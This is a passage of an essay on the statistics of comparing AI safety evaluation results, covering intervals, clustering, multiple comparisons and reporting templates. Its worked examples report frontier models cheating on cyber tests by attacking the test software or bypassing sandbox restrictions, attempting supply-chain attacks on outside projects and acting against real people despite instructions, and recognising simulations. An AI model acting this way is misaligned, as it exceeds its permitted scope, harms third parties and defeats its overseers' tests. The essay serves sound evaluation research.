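Figures from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) show how these choices affect a real comparison. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes tests in which models had to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a simulated computer system. Each task had rules and a defined scope. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model attempted something that the rules prohibited or that was out of scope, such as attacking the software that ran the test. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* gives 475 runs for each of five models, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates. The counts below follow from those figures:

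| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 7.8% |

If all runs are independent, the difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 is 2.7 points, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to 7.0, so chance alone could explain it. The difference between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is 6.3 points, with an interval from 2.4 to 10.3, which chance alone is unlikely to explain.

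However, five models make ten pairs, and three of the ten differences are significant at the 5% level when tested one at a time. To limit the total chance of a false positive, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Only the difference between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview remains significant after this correction. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 shared questions. Five of the 15 differences were significant before correction and three afterwards. In a simulation of four equally good models, uncorrected tests found at least one false difference 19% of the time.

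Clustering by task could weaken the remaining result, but AISI's post does not give the number of tasks or the number of runs per task. Suppose there were 95 tasks with five runs each and an ICC of 0.5. The interval for GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview would then depend on how similar their dangerous tasks were:

| Assumption | Standard error | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| All runs independent | 2.0 points | 2.4 to 10.3 points |
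| Clustered, harm rates uncorrelated across tasks | 3.5 points | −0.5 to 13.2 points |
| Clustered, correlation of 0.5 | 2.7 points | 1.0 to 11.6 points |
| Clustered, correlation of 0.8 | 2.1 points | 2.2 to 10.4 points |

Here "harm" means attempted cheating. If both models attempted the same tasks and tended to cheat on the same ones, pairing would cancel most of the extra uncertainty from clustering. If they cheated on unrelated tasks, the difference would no longer be significant. The difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 would remain non-significant in all four rows. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) used a suitable method, computing intervals by resampling both tasks and runs.

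Even with more runs, the ranking could be wrong if cheating was easier to detect in some models than in others. AISI used a language model to flag cheating, and describes the rates as lower bounds because this monitor may have missed some attempts. If it caught 90% of GPT-5.4's attempts but only 50% of Mythos Preview's, both models would have a true rate of about 16%. A gap that large may be unlikely, but the post gives no detection rates by model. The monitor normally reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions, but AISI didn't have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

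The rates also combine very different kinds of cheating. According to The Decoder, the GPT models mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet for solutions, while the Claude models tended to bypass their test environment's restrictions. The model with the lowest cheating rate therefore may not be the one that would do the least damage by cheating.

### Comparing training methods

All of these comparisons are between particular sets of weights. Showing that one training method produces safer models than another takes several training runs of each. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, two versions of a single design, made with different random seeds, had significantly different prediction errors, with a gap of 0.013 (95% interval 0.005 to 0.021). If those two models had come from different methods, a researcher with one run of each could easily have attributed the seed's effect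 to the method.

Suppose the harm rates of models trained with the same method have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and testing each model adds a standard error of 1 point. With one model per method, the standard error of the difference between two methods is $\sqrt{2(2^2 + 1^2)} \approx 3.2$ points. Running ten times as many tests per model would lower it only to 2.9 points, while training five models per method would lower it to 1.4.

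Reinforcement learning faced this problem before language models did, because agents trained with the same algorithm often differ greatly in skill. Papers commonly ranked algorithms by average or median scores from a handful of training runs per task, without intervals. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, proposed three tools for working with so few runs:

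- The interquartile mean pools the scores of all runs on all tasks, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. It is less sensitive to outliers than the mean and uses more of the data than the median.
- Stratified bootstrap intervals come from resampling the training runs on each task with replacement, recalculating the overall score thousands of times and taking the middle 95% of the results.
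- The probability of improvement is the chance that a random run of one algorithm beats a random run of the other on the same task, averaged over tasks. Ties count as half.

The first and third tools can hide the runs that matter most for safety. Suppose eight training runs of a method produce models with harm rates of 0%, 0%, 1%, 1%, 1%, 1%, 2% and 30%. The interquartile mean is 1%, but the average is 4.5%. If a second method always produces a harm rate of 1.5%, the first has a 75% chance of producing the safer model, even though its models cause three times as much harm on average. An evaluator should therefore also report the average and the worst run. The bootstrap can't account for runs that never took place, so if only the first seven models existed, it would not reveal the possibility of a 30% harm rate. Resampling only the training runs also limits the conclusions to the tasks tested.

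Training a large language model several times is often too expensive, so researchers sometimes average over checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* does this to compare two training runs on SWE-bench Verified. With pairing, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, and averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. This is much better evidence that the two resulting models differ. But it comes from only one training run of each kind, so it provides little evidence about what would happen if the developers repeated the training.

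### Robot policies and a second set of runs

Repeating the test runs takes fewer resources than repeating the training, and it can show which differences are fragile. In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) tested six policies that control a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They used 400 starting situations, ten for each of 40 tasks. In each one, the robot faced six disturbances one at a time, such as a shifted camera, dimmer light or a reworded instruction, and then all six at once. They tested one released version of each policy and caution against attributing differences between the policies to their design or training.

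The main comparison is between two conditions for the same policy. One figure is the share of situations in which the robot succeeded under every disturbance separately, and the other is the share in which it succeeded under all six together. The study repeated this at three levels of severity. For three policies that act at random, it then ran everything again with a new seed and the same situations:

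| Policy at medium severity | First set of runs | Second set of runs |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | −7.0 points (95% interval −13.5 to −0.5) | −3.0 points |
| SmolVLA | +5.5 points (95% interval 1.75 to 9.5) | Interval includes zero |

Neither difference was significant the second time, though several larger ones were. The two effects may still be nonzero. The first interval for π0.5 barely excluded zero and already included −3.0, and the two results average −5.0. But a reader who saw only the first set would have been too confident in the sign.

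A signed difference can be unstable when it is a small gap between two larger numbers. In the first set of runs with π0.5, 20.25% of situations went from success under each separate disturbance to failure under all six together, and 13.25% went the other way. In the second set, the figures were 18.5% and 15.5%. Each figure changed by at most 2.25 points, but in opposite directions, so the difference between them fell from 7 points to 3.

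The two numbers are also informative when they cancel. For OpenVLA-OFT at medium severity, the outcome changed in 27.25% of situations, but the overall success rate moved by only 0.25 points. Similarly, two AI agents with the same harm rate may cause harm on different tasks, so replacing one with the other would protect some customers and endanger others.

With a stochastic policy, some of these changes are due to chance. If every situation has a 15% failure rate, two runs under identical conditions will disagree in 25.5% of situations on average. Sawada and Kasahara cite the stable rates in the second set of runs as evidence that randomness doesn't explain the changes, but chance alone would also produce a stable rate of disagreement. A better check is to compare how often two runs of the same policy disagree under the same condition with how often they disagree under different conditions.

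### Do two samples come from the same distribution?

Sometimes the evaluator wants to know whether two policies are identical. For example, a company may suspect that its provider has replaced the model it tested with a compressed or altered version. The old test results still apply if the two versions give every possible output the same probability in every situation.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed tests for this in *Model Equality Testing*. They sample answers to the same prompts from both sources and measure how similar the answers are within each source and between the two. With a similarity function $k$, the distance between the sources is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

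$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(X,X')] + \mathbb{E}[k(Y,Y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(X,Y)]$$

$X$ and $X'$ are two independent answers from the first model, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are two from the second. Suppose the first model answers a prompt with "yes" 60% of the time and "no" otherwise, while the second gives each answer half the time. If $k$ is 1 for identical answers and 0 for different ones, the squared distance between the two answer distributions is $E[k(X, X')] + E[k(Y, Y')] - 2E[k(X, Y)] = 0.52 + 0.50 - 2 \times 0.50 = 0.02$. For longer texts, $k$ can count the positions at which two answers match.

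Samples from identical models also differ by chance, so the tester needs a threshold for the distance. One way to set it is to pool both models' answers to each prompt, divide them at random into two groups and recalculate the distance, repeating this thousands of times. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the recalculated ones, the models probably differ.

With an average of ten answers per prompt, the tests had a median power of 77.4% to detect a range of alterations. Gao and colleagues then examined 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 produced a different distribution of answers from the weights Meta had released.

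Two policies can have different output distributions and still be equally safe. If one version of a model refuses a harmful request with "I can't help with that" and another with "I'm unable to assist", a test that compares texts will easily detect the difference, although both versions refuse every time. Detecting a difference is a good reason to repeat the safety evaluation, but it doesn't show whether the harm rate has risen or fallen.

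A comparison that finds no difference between two policies is weak evidence about rare harm. Suppose an altered model differs from the original only in giving a harmful answer about once in every 1,000 uses. A sample of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of containing no harmful ones, and a single harmful answer would hardly change the average similarity. Over a million uses, the altered model would give about 1,000 harmful answers that the original would not.

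Evaluators can instead compare scores for the behaviour they care about. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method for detecting changes in how a model tends to behave. It uses paired questions and equivalence tests, and it resamples whole questions instead of individual wordings. It also includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, so any difference it finds is a false alarm. If a method meant to have a 5% error rate produces false alarms much more often than that, its intervals are too narrow to trust when comparing two different models.

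## What do evaluators report, and what do guidelines ask for?

Readers can compare two published harm rates only if they know how many runs lie behind each one, under which settings, and what counted as one observation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a model released in September. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, describe AISI's simulated tests of the same model. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) covers a later AISI test in which models had to break into a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The percentages and counts from these tests measure different things:

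| Test | Conditions | One observation | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, fixed jailbreak prompts | Production safeguards off | One attack | Share refused, with 95% intervals |
| OpenAI, adaptive jailbreaks | Production safeguards off | A series of $n$ attempts | Share of series with no unsafe help |
| OpenAI, prompt injection | Automated attacks | One query | Average share of attacks resisted |
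| AISI, supply-chain attacks | Cyber classifiers off, maximum reasoning effort, at most 200 turns | One run, with five per scenario | Share of runs that reach each stage of an attack |
| AISI, Zero Energy | Safeguards off | One completed run | Successes, with median time and cost |

### Several rates in one system card

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusal training. For adaptive jailbreaks, OpenAI reports an all-of-n safe rate, so one unsafe answer in $n$ attempts counts as a failure. For prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, it reports an average. The share of these indirect attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If every attack had the same independent chance of success, an attacker with 100 tries would still get through at least once 19% of the time, down from 98%.

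The choice of prompts also affects the comparison with older models. OpenAI built its main safety benchmark around cases that its existing models handled badly, and the fixed jailbreak prompts came from attacker models that had been told to beat earlier GPT models. OpenAI warns that the results don't represent ordinary traffic and that low scores for the older models are expected. Because the policies are stochastic, some of the original failures also happened by chance, so even the old models would probably score better if tested again on the same prompts.

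OpenAI also replayed internal coding tasks and found about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour with GPT-6 Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol across 54,218 tasks. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for Astra's rate is 31% to 70% of Sol's, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, which the total doesn't show.

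AISI found the opposite ranking in its simulations, where Astra attacked outside targets more often than Sol. Both results can be correct because OpenAI's figure is an average over its employees' coding tasks, while AISI's comes from hard cybersecurity challenges designed to bring out one kind of attack.

### How many runs are behind 29.2% and 6.3%?

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker slips malicious code into software that the target uses. Souly and colleagues tested whether a model stuck on a cybersecurity challenge would do this to an outside open-source project. A language model wrote 100 scenarios, and other language models simulated all the tools, so no real systems were at risk. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. GPT-5.5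 never tried to, but it was tested on fewer scenarios.

Souly and colleagues set aside the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra to act out of scope in early tests. They used the other 90 to measure behaviour across the full range, and ran each scenario five times. This implies 450 planned runs per model, or 500 if the percentages cover all 100 scenarios. No whole number of runs out of 450 or 500 rounds to Sol's 6.3%, so a few of its runs were probably missing or excluded.

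The exact number of runs affects the uncertainty less than how the runs cluster by scenario. With 450 independent runs, Astra's 95% interval would be 25% to 33%. If runs of the same scenario have an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.5, the design effect is 3 and the interval widens to 22% to 37%. Astra and Sol differ by 22.9 points, with an interval of about 15 to 31 points under the same assumption, even without any benefit from pairing, so AISI's ranking of these two models is solid for scenarios of this kind.

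It is less clear how far this extends to other scenarios. A model wrote all 100 scenarios through one process, following instructions that described the kinds of situation likely to produce the behaviour. In that respect, the scenarios resemble tasks written from a single template.

The 200-turn limit is also part of the estimand. Astra's runs often ended while it was still trying to solve a simulated CAPTCHA or get a disposable email address, so Souly and colleagues call the percentages a lower bound on what longer runs would show. The model that ran the simulation also occasionally rewound a run and tried a different approach, which could raise the percentages because it gave the tested model more than one chance to attack, as in an any-of-k rate.

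In the same tests, Astra took unsanctioned actions against outside targets in 26 of 50 runs, but in only 4 of 49 after the testers added a sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. These runs used ten scenarios chosen because they produced the behaviour most often, so 52% is not Astra's general rate. The comparison is still informative because both versions used the same scenarios. The fall from 52% to 8% would still be statistically significant with a design effect of 3, although ten scenarios are too few to estimate its size precisely.

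### Ten attempts at a cyber range

A cyber range is a simulated network that testers use to measure how well a model can carry out an attack. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a range called The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10, a figure that also appears in Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*. The success rate had doubled, but the exact 95% intervals overlap widely:

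| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |

Two intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant, so it is better to test the difference directly. If the two checkpoints were equally good and the nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts, a split at least as uneven as three and six would occur 37% of the time. With ten attempts each, these results therefore can't show whether the newer checkpoint is better. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, the power formula gives about 40 attempts per checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

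Small samples are more useful for showing that a model can complete the attack at all, since three successes are enough to show this. The number of successes also depends on how long the agent may work. AISI has found that raising the limit on an agent's computing resources changes its measured capability, so a report of "6 of 10" needs to include the limit.

The Zero Energy results, published in December 2026, leave little doubt that the newer models outperform the older one. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The exact intervals are 74% to 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 72% to 100% for GPT-6 Astra. If Sol also had 12 attempts, its interval would be 0% to 26%.

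The two successful models can't be ranked by success rate, but they differed in speed and cost. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost \$168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and \$429 for GPT-6 Astra. These costs also explain why evaluators make so few attempts, since 40 runs of GPT-6 Astra would cost about \$17,000.

An infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Leaving that run out is reasonable if the problem had nothing to do with the model, but slow runs are exposed to such problems for longer and may also be the most likely to fail. Counting the run as a failure gives 11 successes in 12 runs, with an interval of 62% to 99.8%. Readers can make this check when a report gives the number of both planned and completed runs.

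The main problem with the test was a mistake in the network's configuration, which let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. Every run shared this mistake, so more runs would not have fixed the problem, and the intervals apply only to the network as it was set up. The network also had no security team responding to the attack and lacked one of Windows' standard protections. AISI plans to test starting points both inside and outside the network in the next version.

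### Counting what happened in an incident

In July 2026, AISI discovered that models had acted against real people and organisations during a comparison of two cyber ranges. AISI had tested seven models over 122 runs. CyberScoop reports that two of the models took 19 malicious actions in 10 of those runs.

From these counts, there were about 16 malicious actions per 100 runs, and 8% of runs contained at least one. Two of the seven models produced all of them. If the 122 runs were split equally among the models, those two made about 35 runs, and about 29% of those runs contained a malicious action. The 8% figure is an average over all seven models, which no customer would use as a group.

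*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined the most serious of these runs, in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. The researchers edited the summary of the model's earlier work and let the model continue with simulated tools. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample when the summary contained 16 edits indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

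The exact interval for 3 of 25 is 3% to 31%. This shows that the instruction greatly reduced the attacks but did not reliably stop them. But all 25 samples continued the same original run, so the interval applies only to this situation.

Järviniemi and colleagues also report that models reasoned explicitly about harm in 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked. The denominator differs from model to model, and Claude Opus 5.5 has no percentage because it never attacked. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the investigation because it too often recognised the simulation, and reporting that exclusion is more useful than publishing a rate that readers can't interpret.

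### What is binding and what is voluntary?

The binding rules are general. The EU AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models sets out how to do this. Its safety chapter requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Companies that don't sign the code can show that they comply with the Act in another way.

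For a stochastic policy, reproducibility can usefully be taken to mean that another evaluator who repeats the test should get a similar harm rate, within the stated uncertainty, even if individual runs differ. External validity means that the results carry over to real use, and no number of repeats can establish that.

The more detailed guidance is voluntary:

| Guidance | Status | What it asks for |
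|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft of January 2026, for voluntary use | Statistical analysis with uncertainty, and claims with suitable qualifications |
| International Network's best practice | Voluntary guide of July 2026 for outside evaluators | Enough test items and trials for adequate power within the budget |
| STREAM | Voluntary standard of 2025 | Transparent reporting of chemical and biological tests in model reports |
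| SafeLLM4SE | Proposal by one researcher, September 2026 | A minimum set of results and settings for software-engineering tests |

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the AI 800-2 draft until 31 March 2026. The draft is separate from NIST AI 800-3, the report on benchmark and generalised accuracy. The International Network, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, based its own guide partly on the draft.

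That guide asks evaluators to first define what they are measuring, to score every model the same way, and to check automated graders against human judgements on a representative sample. It does not cover interpreting results, testing agents, or testing how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Many harm rates, including AISI's 29.2%, come from the last two kinds of test. The International Network notes that its practices also apply to many agent tests, but the guide has no guidance specific to them.

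### Should reliability be an objective in its own right?

The NIST draft lists the number of trials per test item as a setting that trades cost against uncertainty. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that this is too weak and that repeated runs should be a basic requirement. More trials make the average more precise and show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time or on different ones. If it fails on the same tasks, developers can investigate them.

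The comment draws on over 500 benchmark runs of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It divides reliability into consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, the agent's ability to predict its own failures, and the severity of those failures. Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while an overall score for the first three of these qualities improved only slightly. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a more capable model is more reliable.

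The comment's own tests used five runs per task. That is enough to compare consistency across many tasks, but not to certify an agent on any single task, since an agent that succeeds 70% of the time will pass all five runs 17% of the time. As with Larsen's stability index, a high consistency score doesn't mean an agent is safe. Princeton University partly addresses this by asking for worst-case results and the distribution of failure severity alongside the average.

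The NIST draft already suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each item as well as totals. The comment proposes adding how much each item's results vary between runs. This would take little extra work, because evaluators have the data once the runs finish.

### A minimum standard and its limits

Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, turns similar advice into a table that researchers can fill in. The table has entries for the average result, its variation between runs, a confidence interval, the number of runs and the rule for stopping. It also covers the model version, decoder settings, exact prompts, date, scoring method and resources used.

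For results with two possible outcomes, Ortin recommends the Wilson score interval, which works much better near 0% than the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Testers continue until the interval is narrow enough or the budget runs out. This rule needs care when harm is rare. If the target is a total width of 10 percentage points, a test with no harmful runs can stop after 35 runs, when the interval is 0% to 9.9%. But an agent that causes harm in 5% of runs would have a 17% chance of producing 35 clean runs. A target width of 1 point would require 381 clean runs.

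AISI's optstop tool also stops tests when estimates are precise or stable enough. As with Broadwater's curves, a stable estimate of zero is weak evidence about rare failures, so the precision setting is safer for harm rates.

Ortin fills in the table for two models on the 164 programming problems of HumanEval. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the two, solved 93.35% of the problems on average over 30 passes, with a 95% interval from 92.9% to 93.8%. Ortin states that this interval covers repeated passes over these same problems. For a claim about other, similar problems, the reported variation between passes implies an interval of about 90% to 96%, more than seven times as wide. His template has no separate entry for the population that a claim covers, so a reader who misses the explanation could use the wrong interval.

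### A reporting template

The template below adds that entry, the unit of randomisation and a list of what the test did not sample. The evaluation is invented and uses the disk agent.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and settings | Disk agent, version 3.2; temperature 0.7; medium effort; no fallback model; at most 100 steps |
| Unit of randomisation | New token seed and restored disk for every run; one set of weights throughout |
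| Tasks and runs | 200 clean-up jobs, drawn at random from the August logs of 200 different customers; three runs each |
| Stopping rule | Number of runs fixed in advance; all 600 completed |
| Estimand | Probability that a run deletes a file the customer asked to keep, averaged over jobs like those in the logs |
| Scoring | A program checks the disk after each run |
| Result | 12 harmful runs out of 600, or 2.0% |
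| 95% interval | 1.0% to 4.2%, with the task as the unit of analysis |
| Results by task | No harmful runs on 192 tasks, one or two on 7, three on 1 |
| Not sampled | Other training runs and settings, tool time-outs, hostile users, changes in behaviour when the agent recognises a test |

The interval in the table is calculated from the results by task. The standard error across the 200 task averages is 0.77 points, the same as 330 independent runs would give, so the Wilson formula is applied with 330 runs. Treating all 600 runs as independent would give a narrower interval of 1.1% to 3.5%. If the company's limit were 4%, it would clear the agent for release using the narrower interval but not using the correct one.
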